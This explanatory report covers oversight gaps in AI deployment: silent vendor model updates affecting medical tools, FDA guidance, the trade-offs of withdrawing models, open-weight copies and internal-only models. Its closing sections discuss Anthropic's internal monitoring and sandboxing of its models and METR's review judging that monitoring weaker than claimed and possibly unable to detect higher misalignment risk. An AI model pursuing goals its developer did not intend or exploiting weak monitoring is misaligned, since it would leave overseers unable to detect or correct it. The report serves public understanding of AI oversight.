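Language models add another difficulty because a device's maker may rent the underlying model from a developer that changes it. Workshop participants were unsure how to handle changes that the maker can't clearly see. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance. If a hospital's note-summarising tool had relied on a model that changed without advance notice, doctors would have had no reason to check the summaries more carefully.

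The FDA is still working out what to measure. Tazbaz and Nicol, two of its staff, note in *A Lifecycle Management Approach toward Delivering Safe, Effective AI-enabled Health Care* that early AI standards often give general advice without specifics. In January 2025, the agency proposed guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycles, and in September it asked the public how to measure their performance in real use. In January 2026, it relaxed its approach to some software that advises doctors, so its oversight of devices will not cover every medical use of AI.

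### Taking a system out of use

A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Deciding whether withdrawal will help is often harder. Suppose a hospital's AI system misses 50 of every 1,000 urgent cases at launch and 100 after drift. If staff working without it would miss 150, switching it off would do more harm than leaving it on while the maker repairs it. Restoring an earlier version doesn't always work either. In the breast-screening case, the AI had not changed, so the clinic would have had to adjust the AI to the new images or undo the update to the X-ray equipment.

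People can also become attached to a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend. The company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. Businesses need time to test a new model, because software that works well with one model may fail with another. Developers can give notice of planned changes and keep the previous version ready to run, but notice is little use in an emergency, and the previous version may be faulty too.

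Once other people have copied a model's weights, the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw those copies. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. The developer has no usage records or classifiers on other people's machines, so it relies on outsiders to report misuse.

### Models used only inside a company

If a company never sells a model, customers cannot complain about it and regulators cannot order it off the market. Salvador's *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised use inside a company first among the difficulties of running an approval system. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had a model, Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and that it had no plans to release.

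California's law partly covers the internal use of models. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries. Duties under EU law mainly begin when a company puts a model on the market.

Anthropic's public *Risk Report* (2026) describes automated reviews of models' actions inside the company and safeguards that block dangerous actions, such as confining a model to an isolated computer environment. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developer did not intend, as low, up from very low in February.

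METR's assessment was less reassuring. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

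The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR could not check Anthropic's account against company records. Anthropic could also veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, which makes the criticism more credible. If METR is right about why the risk is low, the rating will become less reliable as models improve, unless monitoring improves too.

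Later reviews should have better evidence. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

If a developer misses a reason to stop using a model, these evaluators may spot it, but they have no power to order the developer to stop. Switching off an internal model wouldn't undo its work, since the code it wrote and any newer models it helped to train could stay in use.
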